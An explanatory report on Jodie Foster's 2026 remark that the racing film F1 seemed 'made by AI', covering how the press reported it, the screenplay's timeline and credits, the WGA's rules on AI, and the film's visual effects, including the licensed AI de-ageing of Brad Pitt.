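# Jodie Foster's suggestion that the film F1 was made with AI

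## What Jodie Foster said about F1

On 30 June 2026 the American actor and director Jodie Foster suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) had made *F1*, a 2025 motor-racing film starring Brad Pitt. She was speaking at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado with Michael Lynton, a former chief executive of Sony Pictures. "F1 was made by AI," she said. "Wasn't it?" *Jodie Foster Assumed Brad Pitt’s F1 Was Made with AI* (Coplan, 2026) reports that she said this with a laugh and a smile, then gave her reasons, which mostly concerned the structure of the story and the sound of the dialogue. News sites in the United States, Britain, Australia and Pakistan picked up the remark from 2 July.

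Foster was 63 at the time. She has acted in films since the 1970s, including *Taxi Driver*, *The Silence of the Lambs* and *Contact*, and has won an Academy Award. She did not work on *F1* and based her reasons on watching the finished film.

Joseph Kosinski directed *F1*, and Ehren Kruger is credited as its writer. Pitt plays Sonny Hayes, once the most promising driver in Formula One. An accident nearly ended his career almost three decades before the story begins. According to DGA's *Director Joseph Kosinski discusses F1*, an old friend who owns a struggling team talks Hayes out of retirement to mentor a gifted rookie, Joshua Pearce (Damson Idris), who becomes his teammate and rival. The film was a large commercial success for its backer, Apple, taking about $634 million in cinemas worldwide. It received four Academy Award nominations, for best picture, film editing, visual effects and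 sound, and won for sound.

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns learned from existing examples. A language model is generative AI that writes text, and the best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it until it is good at predicting how a passage continues. The model then writes by repeatedly predicting and adding a small piece of text. A screenwriter could ask one for a whole scene, a few alternative lines or comments on a draft. Some image and video generators make a picture from a written description, and others change footage already recorded by a camera.

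Visual effects are an older and much wider category than generative AI. The term covers any images that artists add or alter after filming, most of which they make with ordinary graphics software, without AI. *F1*'s nomination for visual effects therefore doesn't mean that the film used generative AI.

### The conversation with Michael Lynton

The session was titled "Who Owns the Future of Hollywood". Two written accounts differ on the order in which Foster made her points.

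Dark Horizons' *Jodie Foster* relies on the trade paper *Variety*. In that account, Foster first talked about how visual effects and digital technology had changed the film business during her career, and she described AI as "one more giant step forward" in that change. She said she was not speaking of *F1* "disparagingly", since the film had made millions of dollars, but that "the structure was exactly the structure that you would learn in school" and the actors spoke their lines "exactly the way it would be written if a computer was writing". She added that the filmmakers had managed to "dominate the technology to make something big and beautiful", and that potentially "a lot of the information comes from other places".

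Lynton then asked whether AI was going to replace actors and writers. Foster answered that "we do replace people" already, for example in crowd scenes, where studios save money by copying extras. She said the industry was "getting rid of a lot of jobs". She hoped unions would step in and tell studios that they could use an actor 20 times as long as they were going to "pay him 20 times". According to TheWrap's *Jodie Foster Is Convinced ‘F1’ Was Made With AI*, she also said in this answer that film workers could accept the technology as long as they kept "the dignity of the craft".

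*Jodie Foster is convinced F1 'was made by AI'* (2026), an Australian Associated Press story in Hunter Valley News, puts the question about replacement before the remark about *F1* and quotes a different answer. Asked whether AI could replace writers or actors, Foster said, "We're already doing that", and mentioned face-swapping, which she said the film industry could do better than anyone with a phone. She referred to films "that are already out there" and then, in this account, cited *F1* as an example.

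The two answers are compatible, since Foster may well have talked about both face-swapping and crowds, with each reporter including only one. Whether she mentioned *F1* before or after the question matters more, because it changes what the film was an example of. If the question came first, she was naming *F1* as a film in which AI had already done the work of writers or actors. If the question came afterwards, she was using *F1* to illustrate a new stage in the history of film technology, and her point about replacing people concerned extras in crowd scenes, with no stated link to *F1*. TheWrap's story includes video of her comments, which is better evidence of the order than either written account.

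Film studios were swapping faces before 2026. Fortune (2022) reported a talk by Rob Bredow of Lucasfilm, the company behind *Star Wars*, who said that his colleagues preferred the term "face swap" to "deep fakes" because they combined a learning algorithm with many other tools. Bredow said that a face swap had once taken ten artists six weeks, but that the new method, after training on the right material, could produce results on minutes of footage within seconds. His account supports Foster's claim that studios already altered faces this way. It doesn't show that the makers of *F1* did so, but the film does contain one documented case, a sequence in which a trained model made Pitt look younger. Foster doesn't mention that sequence in her published comments.

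Near the end of Dark Horizons' account, Foster said everyone would love filmmakers to "dominate AI, and never lose sight of that". If they could do so consistently, she said, "we will be able to make things that reflect us". Most outlets quoted this hope alongside her remark about *F1*. She had used the same verb about that film, whose makers had been able to "dominate the technology". Together, the two passages suggest that she saw *F1* as close to a success story, in which people stayed in charge of the technology and made a big, handsome, profitable film with it. She was far from calling the film worthless, although her praise is odd given her suggestion that a computer might have written it.

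She was less sure that the arrangement would last. In the Australian agency's version, Foster asks whether filmmakers will be able to dominate technology, then asks "(Will) that particular technology (last) longer than a couple of years", and answers "I don't know." The agency's editors added the two bracketed words. Without them, the second question reads as a continuation of the first, and she seems to have been asking whether people could stay in command of AI for more than a couple of years. That fits the rest of what she said much better than a doubt about whether AI would survive.

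### Foster's own use of AI

Foster did not want filmmakers to refuse AI. She thought it useful for "small helpful things", and Film News' *Jodie Foster wonders if F1 movie was made with AI* (2026) lists storyboarding, in which artists draw the planned shots in sequence, and previsualisation, in which a crew makes rough moving images of a scene to plan it. Both are done before shooting starts, and audiences don't normally see them.

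Her other favourable example, which did reach the screen, came from a French mystery in which she stars as Lilian Steiner, a psychiatrist who becomes convinced that one of her patients was murdered. Coplan's report, which draws on *Variety*'s, calls the film *My Private Life*, but the correct English title is *A Private Life*. Festival de Cannes' listing, *Vie privée*, gives that title and names Rebecca Zlotowski as director and 2025 as the year of production. The sequence Foster had in mind takes place under hypnosis. A picture caption from Michigan Public (2026) describes it as a hallucinatory dream that takes Lilian to Paris during the Second World War.

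In her director's note in the press kit, Unifrance's *Vie privée*, Zlotowski wrote that she had conceived some of the film's images with the help of written scripts and AI-generated pictures. She wanted the strange, artificial texture of such pictures, which she compared to that of dreams and things people repress. She told The JC that she scripted ideas, the ideas became images, and the images went onto a very large virtual set. She defended the choice by citing Alfred Hitchcock, who had hired the surrealist painter Salvador Dalí to create a dream sequence for *Spellbound* (1945). Hitchcock had that tool, she said, and "We have other ones".

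Foster told the Aspen audience that the resulting images "made no sense", but she considered the sequence a success. A critic at Film Obsessive disagreed, calling the use of generative AI for these backdrops a product of "profound inconsideration". The critic described red hallways lined with doors and stairways that lead nowhere definite, and asked why a director would use something artificial to give texture to the human subconscious.

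Foster knew more about how *A Private Life* was made than about *F1*. She had acted in it, and its director had announced that it used AI and explained why. Her remark about *F1* was an inference from the finished film. The AI images in *A Private Life* struck her as senseless, which suited a dream, whereas *F1* made her think of AI because everything in it was so correct.

Foster had been less positive about AI in January 2026. ARY News' *Jodie Foster roasts AI for forgetting her* (2026) reported that she complained in an interview that ChatGPT, when asked to list the *Freaky Friday* films, left out the 1976 original, in which she starred.

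### How the press reported the remark

Foster made the remark on Tuesday 30 June, though most of the articles about it are dated July. TheWrap's story (Ray, 2026) appeared on the evening of 2 July, and many others followed on 3 July.

Nearly all the outlets printed the same few sentences from Foster, but they differed widely on how seriously she meant them. TheWrap wrote that she had "made it clear she believes" AI made the film, and called this her theory. The Australian Associated Press described her as "convinced", and Geo News used the word "labels" in its headline, *Jodie Foster labels ‘F1' as an ‘AI' movie* (2026). By contrast, Lambie (2026), in *Jodie Foster suggests that F1*, wrote that she "jokingly suggests" a computer could have written the film. Dark Horizons said only that *F1* had felt to her as if AI could have made it. One Film News story says that she "wonders" and mentions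 the laugh, while the headline of another, *Jodie Foster is convinced F1 'was made by AI'*, leaves out the doubt.

"Suggested" seems the fairest verb. Foster made a flat statement and then turned it into a question, laughing. She put it as a reaction to watching the film ("I'm like") and said "potentially" about where the material might have come from, so "convinced" is too strong. But "jokingly" plays down the fact that she gave reasons, and that she was speaking in a serious discussion of what AI was doing to her profession.

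Two reports strayed further from Foster's words. The headline of TMZ's *Jodie Foster Bashes Brad Pitt's 'F1' as 'A.I.'-Manufactured* (2026), a celebrity news story, presented her as attacking the film, and the line beneath it attributed the phrase "A.I. Slop" to her. Foster did not use "slop", a contemptuous term for low-quality machine-made material, in any of the quoted passages, and she had called the film big and beautiful. *Jodie Foster Questions if Brad Pitt's 'F1' Was Made by AI* (Srivastava, 2026) presented her remark as criticism of "hyper-polished visuals" and the start of a debate about cinematography and editing, although her stated complaints were about structure and dialogue. Srivastava also wrote that Foster had found the storytelling unpolished, when her point was that it followed the textbook too exactly.

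Apple's representatives did not immediately reply to TheWrap, and Srivastava wrote on 3 July that neither Pitt nor the filmmakers had responded publicly. An unnamed source close to Pitt told TMZ that *F1* was among the best-received films of its year and had the highest box office of Pitt's career. The comment neither confirmed nor denied that anyone used AI. It also did not rebut Foster's suggestion, since she had conceded the film's success before making the remark.

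### What "made by AI" could mean

Srivastava described an argument on social media in which many viewers agreed with Foster that blockbusters had become predictable, while others defended *F1* by pointing to its technical achievements. Both groups could be right, since one was talking about the story and the other about the pictures. "Made by AI" could refer to either, and people can also use the phrase without claiming anything about how the film was made.

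Foster may have meant that a language model wrote the script. Coplan heard the remark this way and paraphrased it as "AI wrote this, didn't it?" Her words about dialogue, which mention a computer writing, and about structure, which is also a matter of writing, fit this reading best. The clause about "information" from "other places" fits too, if she was thinking of the existing texts from which a language model learns. But she said that the lines sounded as they would *if* a computer were writing, which stops short of saying that one did. Her description of the structure as one "that you would learn in school" fits human screenwriters, who do go to school to learn it. If she did mean that a language model wrote the script, the dates and drafts of the screenplay can be evidence for or against that claim.

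Another reading is that AI made or altered the images. Foster's remark that the filmmakers could "dominate the technology to make something big and beautiful" suggests this, since people describe pictures that way more often than screenplays. If the Australian agency has the order right, the mention of face-swapping just beforehand also supports this reading. The "other places" could then be the photographs and footage used to train an image generator. Production records can test this reading too, but the answer may be a matter of degree. If software changed one actor's face in one sequence, it altered some images, but nobody would ordinarily say that it had made the film.

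Foster may instead have meant only that *F1* resembles the work of a machine. Lambie and Dark Horizons understood the remark in roughly this way. Coplan first read it as a claim about authorship but ended up close to this view, writing of a kind of "AI-ification" of films. He took his examples from a colleague's review of *F1*: Pitt playing a version of his usual screen persona, a single edit that skips 20 or so laps, and long stretches with a corporate logo in every shot. He acknowledged that such decisions need not involve AI. Most of what Foster said fits this reading, including the laugh, the conditional about a computer writing and the comparison with school. Production records could not refute it, because a film written and shot entirely by people can still feel mechanical. Readers can check whether *F1* follows the standard pattern as closely as she said.

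The sentence about dominating the technology is the hardest to read as saying only that *F1* resembles something made with AI, because it describes, in the past tense, something the filmmakers did. Foster probably thought, at least half seriously, that they had used AI and used it well, since she used the same verb about AI later in the conversation. She could also have meant film technology in general, as in Dark Horizons' account she had just been talking about digital effects.

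## Who wrote F1, and when

Foster may have meant that a language model wrote the script. Ehren Kruger had joined *F1* as its writer by December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Apple had made the premise public by June 2022. These dates are strong evidence that AI didn't come up with the story. They are much weaker evidence that it wasn't used for revisions, because the filmmakers kept changing the script long after ChatGPT appeared.

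### From the first idea to the shoot

Joseph Kosinski had the idea for *F1* during the COVID-19 pandemic. He told The Ringer that he had become hooked on *Drive to Survive*, a Netflix documentary series about Formula One. Its first season followed the weak teams because it had no inside access to the top ones. Kosinski liked the predicament of young drivers who spend their whole lives trying to reach Formula One and then find themselves "in a slow car trying to prove they belong". In 2021, while finishing *Top Gun: Maverick*, he worked on the idea with the producer Jerry Bruckheimer. He also wrote to Lewis Hamilton, the seven-time world champion, to ask for help.

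On 3 December 2021 studios and streaming services began bidding for the film, which had no title yet. Pitt, Kosinski and Bruckheimer were already attached, as was Kruger, who had co-written *Top Gun: Maverick*. Apple won the bidding, and on 7 June 2022 it announced that Pitt would play "a driver who comes out of retirement to compete alongside a rookie driver" and that Kruger was writing the screenplay (Apple, 2022).

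By then the filmmakers had probably settled the central conflict as well. Kosinski pitched the film to Stefano Domenicali, the head of Formula One, in about April 2022. Kruger's story would center on a rivalry within one team, with no outside villain. Kosinski thought this was important to Domenicali, understandably, since the real teams would appear as themselves.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, but a screenwriter could have used an earlier language model in 2021. The best known was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, which could handle only about 1,500 words at a time, including both the request and the reply. A screenplay for a film as long as *F1* runs to 20,000 words or more. A writer might have got a list of ideas or a short scene out of GPT-3, but could not have left it to write the film. Nothing in the published accounts connects Kruger or Kosinski with GPT-3.

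These dates show when the premise existed, but not when the screenplay was written. No dated first draft appears to be public, though the strikes of 2023 help narrow down the timing. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* recounts that American screenwriters went on strike after their contract ran out at the start of May. Pitt and Idris began filming at Silverstone, the British circuit, in July. Unless somebody broke the strike, the script used at Silverstone was finished by 2 May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release.

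| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Kosinski develops the idea with Bruckheimer |
| 3 December 2021 | Bidding begins, with Kruger attached as writer |
| 7 June 2022 | Apple announces the film and its premise |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2 May 2023 | The writers' strike begins |
| July 2023 | The cast films at Silverstone for about five days; the actors' strike then stops the main shoot |
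| 25 September 2023 | The writers' new agreement, with clauses on AI, takes effect |
| November 2023 | The actors and the studios reach an agreement |
| Summer 2024 | The cast shoots most of the film |
| December 2024 | The cast shoots the third act |
| June 2025 | *F1* opens in cinemas |

The actors' strike ended in 2023, but the production needed real race weekends, and the season was nearly over. Kosinski spent the pause filming at races without his main cast, and the actors filmed at races again the following year. As a result, the last major shoot took place about two years after ChatGPT's release.

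### The credited writers

Kruger has the only screenplay credit on *F1* and shares the story credit with Kosinski. Roughly, "story" covers the basic narrative and its characters, and "screenplay" covers the scenes and dialogue.

A studio cannot decide these credits alone on a film covered by the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union. The union's contract with the studios requires the studio to send its proposed credits to the WGA and to every writer who took part (WGA, 2023). If a writer objects, the WGA can have other writers read the drafts and decide the credits.

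Four more writers, Jez Butterworth, Kara Smith, Aaron Sorkin and Christopher Storer, have a credit for additional literary material, which does not appear on screen. It goes to writers who worked on a script but did not contribute enough to earn a writing credit. Butterworth is a playwright who had co-written an earlier racing film, *Ford v Ferrari*. Storer created the television series *The Bear*. Sorkin wrote *The Social Network* and *The West Wing* and is one of the living screenwriters best known for dialogue. His involvement is relevant to Foster's complaint that the lines sounded computer-written, but the credit does not show when or how much each person wrote, and it is possible that none of his lines survived.

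Apple (2024) still named Kruger alone as the screenwriter when it announced the release plans two years after the original deal. That was accurate for the main credit, but it left out the people who had helped him or would help him later.

The credits are good evidence that at least five professional screenwriters worked on *F1*, but they don't rule out that some of them used AI. The Guild and the studios have agreed that software cannot be a writer, so the credits would list only human names even if somebody had used ChatGPT every day.

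### Lewis Hamilton's notes

Hamilton was one of the film's producers, and his main contribution to the script was to catch things that a racing driver would not believe. He told *Esquire*, in remarks carried by RacingNews365, that Kruger did "a ton of research", watched many races, went to several, and then "went away and wrote up a script". Hamilton would sit with him and object to whatever seemed false. According to GPblog's *Hamilton prevented 'bulls**t scenarios' in F1 movie with Brad Pitt* (2024), his objections covered both racing situations and the engineers' technical dialogue. Kosinski, quoted in GPFans' *Brad Pitt F1 movie director reveals HUGE Hamilton impact on filming*, similarly said that Hamilton joined video calls between races to go through the script "line by line, turn by turn", down to the type of tyre on the car.

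The best example is the accident that ended the first Formula One career of Sonny Hayes, Pitt's character. In the original script, Hayes crashed at the last corner in Monaco and his car caught fire. Hamilton pointed out that drivers take that corner too slowly to have such a crash. As RacingNews365 reports from his interview with *Vanity Fair*, he suggested using a real accident instead, Martin Donnelly's crash during qualifying at Jerez in Spain in 1990. The suspension on Donnelly's Lotus failed and the car hit the barrier at nearly 160 mph, leaving him lying on the track with terrible injuries. Hamilton asked Donnelly for permission to use footage of the crash, and Donnelly agreed. GPblog's *Hamilton lifts the lid on major rewrite in Brad Pitt’s F1 blockbuster* (2025) calls this a last-minute change, but Hamilton does not say in the quotes when he proposed it.

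Hamilton also had smaller notes. He told Kosinski that a sequence at the Hungarian Grand Prix, in which Hayes falls back and clips another car, could happen only at Turn 6. Luciano Bacheta, a former racing champion who trained the actors and doubled for them, corrected the climax in Abu Dhabi, where the script had the team fitting hard tyres for the final laps. He told the filmmakers that hard tyres would make the car slower, and Kosinski changed them to soft ones. We can't tell from the mistake whether a person or a language model made it, since both can get tyre strategy wrong.

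Foster wondered whether "a lot of the information" in *F1* came from other places. Much of it did, and the known sources include a champion's experience, a stunt driver's objection and a real man's accident. Duncan reports in *Lewis Hamilton says Brad Pitt’s character in F1 film has echoes* that when reporters asked Hamilton before the 2025 Austrian Grand Prix where the character of Hayes had come from, he began by saying that Kruger had written the film, not him.

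Hamilton and Kosinski gave these accounts while promoting a film in which both had a stake, and stories about a champion correcting the script are good publicity. But they spoke before Foster made her remark, so they had no suggestion of AI authorship to rebut, and the details are specific enough to believe. They describe a human writer producing a script and human experts correcting it, though a writer who had used ChatGPT for part of a draft could have received the same notes.

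### Rewriting during and after the strikes

Foster's complaint about structure concerns a later stage of the work. The film's editor, Stephen Mirrione, discussed that stage in an interview, Boris FX's *F1*. The production had planned to shoot in the summer of 2023. Because of the actors' strike and the new schedule, he said, "we had a lot of time to really examine the structure of the script". By the summer of 2024 they felt fairly confident that at least the structure was close to right.

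Kruger could not properly have taken part at the start of that pause, because the writers were already on strike when the actors walked out in July. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) gives 27 September as the date from which writers could return to work. Kosinski and Mirrione could still discuss the structure in the meantime, but any rewriting by Guild members must have come after that date, mostly between the autumn of 2023 and the summer of 2024. Those months are the best place to look for AI in the script, because ChatGPT was familiar and cheap by then and the filmmakers had time to spare.

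Mirrione's examples of changes all have ordinary explanations. One change was to the scene in which Ruben, the team owner played by Javier Bardem, tries to talk Hayes into coming back. In an early draft, they had the whole conversation over coffee, in what Mirrione remembered as a hotel room. He expected to be bored by cutting between their faces through pages of explanation. Since Hayes lives in a van, Mirrione suggested moving the conversation around a truck stop, with its laundry, showers and diner, and adding a pinball machine he could cut to whenever he needed to shorten the scene. Mirrione said Kosinski and "the writer" then completely rewrote it.

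The filmmakers took longer to settle how to treat Hayes's old injury. The first draft Mirrione read contained hints of it throughout. He warned Kosinski that drawing too much attention to the injury would let the audience work it out well before Ruben did. They cut the hints until the injury was almost hidden, then spent a long time putting it back. The planned opening showed Hayes dreaming of waves, and test screenings used it for months. Viewers and colleagues kept saying they missed his back story. Some producers wanted to replace the waves with the crash, which Mirrione tried and found too dark. Kosinski then proposed cutting between the two, and the film now opens that way.

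This last change matters for judging Foster's remark. Screenwriting students learn to tell the audience early about the wound that drives the hero. The script of *F1* did this rather indirectly, and the filmmakers made it clearer because people at screenings asked them to. So at least one of the film's textbook features came from test audiences and editing, after the writing and most of the shooting, though a language model might well have given the same advice.

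### What the writers' agreement allowed

AI was one of the main issues in the 2023 writers' strike, and the settlement included a new article on AI. The article's definition of generative AI gives ChatGPT as an example and leaves out the older kinds of AI used in visual effects.

The WGA and the studios agreed that AI is not a person, so it cannot be a "writer" or receive a writing credit. A studio may still give a writer an AI-generated text to work from. If the text is unpublished and the studio tells the writer to base a script on it, the studio must disclose where it came from and pay the writer as though it did not exist. A writer told to rewrite a complete AI screenplay therefore earns at least the minimum fee for a new screenplay, which is higher than the fee for a rewrite. The AI text also does not count as source material when the Guild decides the credits.

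Writers may use AI if the company consents and they follow its policies. The company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright in the film, but it cannot require a writer to use ChatGPT or a similar tool to write a script. Material written using AI with permission counts as the writer's own literary material. Kruger could therefore have used a language model with Apple's consent and still received the sole screenplay credit.

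The Guild's guide, WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the duty of disclosure more broadly than the article does. According to the guide, a company must tell a writer if any material it provides is AI-generated or incorporates AI-generated text. Under either version, the company must tell the writer, but neither the company nor the writer has to tell the audience.

Most of these rules could have applied only to the later work on *F1*, not to the first screenplay or the version that the crew took to Silverstone. The agreement took effect on 25 September 2023, subject to a vote by the members. Film writers are often paid separately for each step of their work, such as a first draft, a rewrite and a polish. If a writer already had a contract of this kind, the new conditions applied from the next step that began after that date. Kruger had been on the project for almost two years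 by then. If he was working in steps, the rules would have covered any rewrite he started from that autumn onwards. They would also have covered any writers the production hired after the agreement took effect.

Only one clause, the ban on treating AI output as a writer's work, also applies to the two sides' earlier agreements. But before September 2023, the Guild's contract did not require writers to ask permission before using ChatGPT. Kruger could have tried it on a draft in the winter of 2022–23 without breaching any Guild rule on AI, though there is no evidence that he did.

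### Whether the filmmakers have answered

Saperstein wrote in *Jodie Foster Says Brad Pitt’s ‘F1’ Seemed Like It Was Made* that *Variety* had asked Foster, Apple and Kruger for comment, but the article includes no reply from any of them. Kruger, Kosinski and Apple do not seem to have made any later statement about AI in the writing. Their silence means little, because Foster made the remark with a laugh and a studio gains nothing by prolonging a story about whether a computer wrote its most successful film.

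Kruger could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty by saying whether he or his colleagues used a language model on any draft. Apple should also know whether one was used for the rewrites after September 2023, because a writer covered by the new rules would have needed the company's permission.

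## Where AI was used in the images of F1

A company called Metaphysic used AI to make Pitt look younger in a sequence of *F1* involving an old videotape of Hayes. The published accounts of the production describe no other use of AI in the film's images. They describe a huge amount of digital work on the racing scenes, but nearly all of it started from footage of real cars and used conventional computer graphics.

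### What the cameras filmed

Kosinski and his cinematographer, Claudio Miranda, wanted Pitt and Damson Idris to drive real cars on real circuits, and the actors mostly did. According to *On the Fast Track for F1* (Dillon, 2025), they drove cars designed for Formula 2, the level below Formula One, which the Mercedes team had modified to look like Formula One cars. Stunt drivers wearing the actors' helmets took over for the harder manoeuvres. The camera equipment made the cars too heavy to reach Formula One speeds, so the filmmakers sped up some shots slightly.

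Miranda couldn't find a camera small enough to sit in front of a driver and good enough for an IMAX screen. He asked Sony for "a sensor on a stick", and Sony built a prototype a few inches across. In Panavision's *Custom solutions behind the cinematography of F1 The Movie*, the camera assistant Dan Ming says the production had 20 of these cameras. Panavision made motorised mounts so that operators in a garage could turn the cameras while the cars were moving. Each car had 15 places for a camera and carried at most four at once. Apple's engineers used iPhone technology to make another camera, small enough to replace the broadcast camera on a Formula One car. Two of the competing cars carried one at each race.

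The crew often had only about ten minutes on the track between the real sessions. Pennington (2025) reports in *BTS* that at Silverstone in 2023, two of the film's cars lined up behind the 20 real ones for the formation lap, the slow lap before a race starts. In Abu Dhabi, after the real winners had left the podium, three cast members climbed it and sprayed champagne in front of the crowd. A viewer could easily mistake such shots for computer-generated ones.

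Kosinski and Miranda refused to film the driving in front of a blue screen or on a volume stage, where large video screens around the set display the background. They ended up with about 5,000 hours of racing footage.

Even so, the finished film has about 2,500 visual effects shots. Their supervisor, Ryan Tudhope, says in TheWrap's *How Ryan Tudhope Made the VFX of ‘F1’ Blend Into the Background* that this is roughly as many as in a big-budget effects film, but that his team was trying to hide them. The effects company Framestore did the largest share. befores & afters' *In-depth on the visual effects of ‘F1’* (2025) credits Industrial Light & Magic with the flashbacks and the scenes at the Daytona circuit, and lists Red Visual Effects as working in-house. Animation Magazine adds Lola VFX and Metaphysic, and says the work took a year and a half.

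The total is a poor measure of how artificial the film is, because it includes both shots that artists rebuilt entirely and shots in which they only removed a camera from a car or corrected the colour of a tyre.

### How artists re-skinned a car

Most of Framestore's work was re-skinning, which means filming a real vehicle and digitally covering it with the look of another. VFX Voice's *FRAMESTORE CLIMBS BEHIND THE WHEEL FOR F1* (2025), an article about Framestore's roughly 1,200 shots, puts re-skinning at around 80% of the effects work. Kosinski and Tudhope had used the method on *Top Gun: Maverick* to turn one kind of jet into another.

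In one shot at the Hungarian Grand Prix, Hayes drives through a trackside sign, which explodes under his car. The production had only six cars for its fictional team, APXGP, and didn't want to fill one with gravel or smash its bodywork. befores & afters' *The art of re-skinning* (2025) explains that a stunt driver hit the sign in a smaller, much cheaper Formula 3 car. This gave the camera operator a real car to follow, and the dust and debris were real too.

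Framestore then needed a digital APXGP car to put over it. Mercedes supplied its computer design files, and the effects team scanned and photographed the actual car on a large turntable. The real teams' cars were harder to copy, because their shapes are secret and nobody would let Framestore measure them. Tudhope photographed them on the grid before races. The artists worked out where he had been standing by matching his photographs to a laser scan of the track, which was detailed enough to show individual stones. They could then locate the screws and logo corners on each car and build the curved surfaces in between. To check a car, they projected the photographs back onto the digital model. If the picture slid as they moved from one photograph to the next, they shifted a point by 10 millimetres and tried again.

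The next step is tracking. Software follows fixed details in the footage from frame to frame to calculate how the camera moved, then does the same for the car, so that the digital car can follow the real one's path. The digital model has to be the right size, because one that is 5% too big would appear 5% too far away.

Tracking captures the movement of the car's body but not of its suspension. Animators added the wheels' contact with the road, the squashing of the tyres, the flexing of the bodywork and the driver's movements. They also had to add vibration, because a digital car without it would look too smooth. In close shots of a real racing car, the highlights on the paint squiggle because the car shakes faster than the camera takes pictures.

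Finally, the artists rendered the digital car, using a computer to calculate how it would look in the light of that shot, and combined it with the footage. Robert Harrington, one of Framestore's supervisors, said that when they simply swapped one car for another, they painted out any parts of the original that stuck out and kept as much of its real shadow as they could. They also restored missing reflections, such as that of a yellow sign in the side of a car, because the crew often filmed in the days after a race, when workers had already taken down the advertising.

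Neither of these accounts of re-skinning describes any use of machine learning, the technique behind generative AI, in which software works out its own rules from examples. In the tracking method that Harrington describes, the software instead uses geometry to calculate where points are in space from the way they shift between pictures. Only his term "in-painting", which means filling the gaps around a replaced car, could refer to AI. Some image generators have a feature of that name, but effects artists also do it by hand or by copying pieces of other frames, and Harrington doesn't say which tools his team used.

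### Race broadcasts and drivers' helmets

Formula One gave the filmmakers hundreds of hours of footage from its race cameras, and the artists altered it to put the fictional team, APXGP, into real races. In TheWrap's *‘F1’ Pit Boss*, Kosinski says he could place an APXGP car wherever he wanted in this footage, but the artists usually covered a car that was already there. A Williams might become an APXGP car, and if the story needed a Ferrari nearby, they might turn a Red Bull into one. The film's editor, Stephen Mirrione, told ProVideo Coalition that they always based a car on "actual physical material" and did not add one that had never existed.

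Matching broadcast pictures to film took a lot of work. Television cameras at races use very long zoom lenses, which make tracking difficult, and expose each frame very briefly so that a car looks sharp when a viewer pauses the picture. Framestore converted the footage to the film's frame rate and added motion blur, the smear a fast object leaves on a longer exposure. Harrington thought this made the cars seem faster than they do on television. None of the accounts mentions machine learning in this work either.

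The sources are less clear about the drivers. The Creative + Tech Orbit's *Making of 'F1'*, a report on a panel with Kosinski and Tudhope, says that "face replacement" put the actors into shots of real Formula One drivers, including 31 shots from Apple's onboard camera. Kosinski described a narrower change, saying that the artists replaced the car, kept the real driver's head movements and covered his helmet with Hayes's or Pearce's. Since the Apple camera sat in a pod behind the driver's head, many of its shots probably showed little or no face.

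Face replacement doesn't always involve AI. For the ballet series *Étoile*, the producers tested three ways of putting an actor's face on a dancer: a computer-generated head, conventional editing of the 2D image, and a mixture of AI and other techniques. befores & afters' *Need to do a face swap?* (2025) reports that the mixture was chosen, but that all three were serious candidates. The Creative + Tech Orbit doesn't say which method the makers of *F1* used for the drivers, and it mentions Metaphysic only in connection with the younger Pitt.

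Some of the movement that looks least natural in these shots is real. When Framestore's artists tracked the drivers' helmets and hands, the supervisor Nicolas Chevallier thought frames were missing because the drivers' heads seemed to jump across the cockpit. He checked the footage frame by frame and found that the forces in the car had thrown their heads from side to side in less than a frame.

### Rain and crashes

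The actors were on strike in 2023 when the crew filmed at Monza in Italy for the race scene, and the race schedule and the resurfacing of the track prevented a return the following year. befores & afters' *Breaking down a scene from ‘F1’* (2026) reports that the crew instead filmed Pitt and Idris at Silverstone, in a cockpit on a moving rig that sprayed them with water. Framestore then replaced the Silverstone background with Monza, using a laser scan and footage from a vehicle carrying several cameras.

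The story needed a wet race, but it had not rained at Monza, so Framestore made the road look wet and added droplets and spray with fluid simulations, which calculate how water moves. Lewis Hamilton told the artists that nobody could drive in that much water on dry-weather tyres, and VFX Voice reports that he asked them to cut the rain by at least half.

For Pearce's crash in the same race, the special effects supervisor, Keith Dawson, built a ramp that launched a real car at 120 miles an hour at Brands Hatch, an English circuit standing in for Monza. On the first attempt, the car landed short of the sign it was meant to hit. The crew raised the pressure, and the car flew far past the sign into the trees, which Tudhope thought was better than the plan. Artists then removed the cameras attached to the car, replaced its floor and enlarged the explosion.

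The crash in Las Vegas was fully digital. In the script, a car hits a chain-link fence at 220 miles an hour, beside packed stands, on a street circuit that exists for only three nights a year. The filmmakers decided a real stunt would be far too dangerous. They planned the shot from footage of crashes at the Indianapolis 500 and Daytona, and filmed the backgrounds during practice sessions. Kosinski said Tudhope and his team spent a year on the shot.

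According to Framestore's case study, the company created the film's crashes by calculating the speeds and movements of real accidents and feeding them into simulations. These calculated how carbon fibre would break and how gravel and debris would fly. Such simulations follow rules about forces and materials that programmers have written, so they don't need to learn from thousands of examples of crashes. Neither Kosinski nor Framestore mentions machine learning in connection with these simulations.

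Foster had recommended AI for previsualisation. Framestore did this planning for *F1* with Unreal Engine, a program for building video games. Before anyone built a camera mount, its artists could move a virtual camera around a virtual car to see whether the mount would give Kosinski the view he wanted.

### How Metaphysic made Pitt younger

Metaphysic became known for deepfake videos of Tom Cruise that spread on TikTok. It then made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look decades younger in Robert Zemeckis's film *Here* (2024). The makers of *F1* considered several companies and methods before choosing Metaphysic for their videotape of the young Sonny Hayes.

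De-ageing, or altering footage to make an actor look younger, doesn't have to involve AI. Kosinski had already done it in his first film, *Tron: Legacy* (2010), in which Jeff Bridges meets a digital version of his younger self. Loving and Taylor's *F1’s Pit Crew How They Did It* describes that film as at the cutting edge of the technique. Metaphysic's method differs because its software learns the younger face from old footage, so artists don't have to model it in three dimensions.

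The footage of Pitt came from *A River Runs Through It*, a 1992 drama he made in his late twenties. Tudhope told The Creative + Tech Orbit's panel that the biggest challenge was "just getting the rights to the footage to train those models". Apple worked with the older film's producers and studio to license it specifically to train an AI model. Foster's guess about information from other places is literally true of this sequence, although the filmmakers had permission to use the footage.

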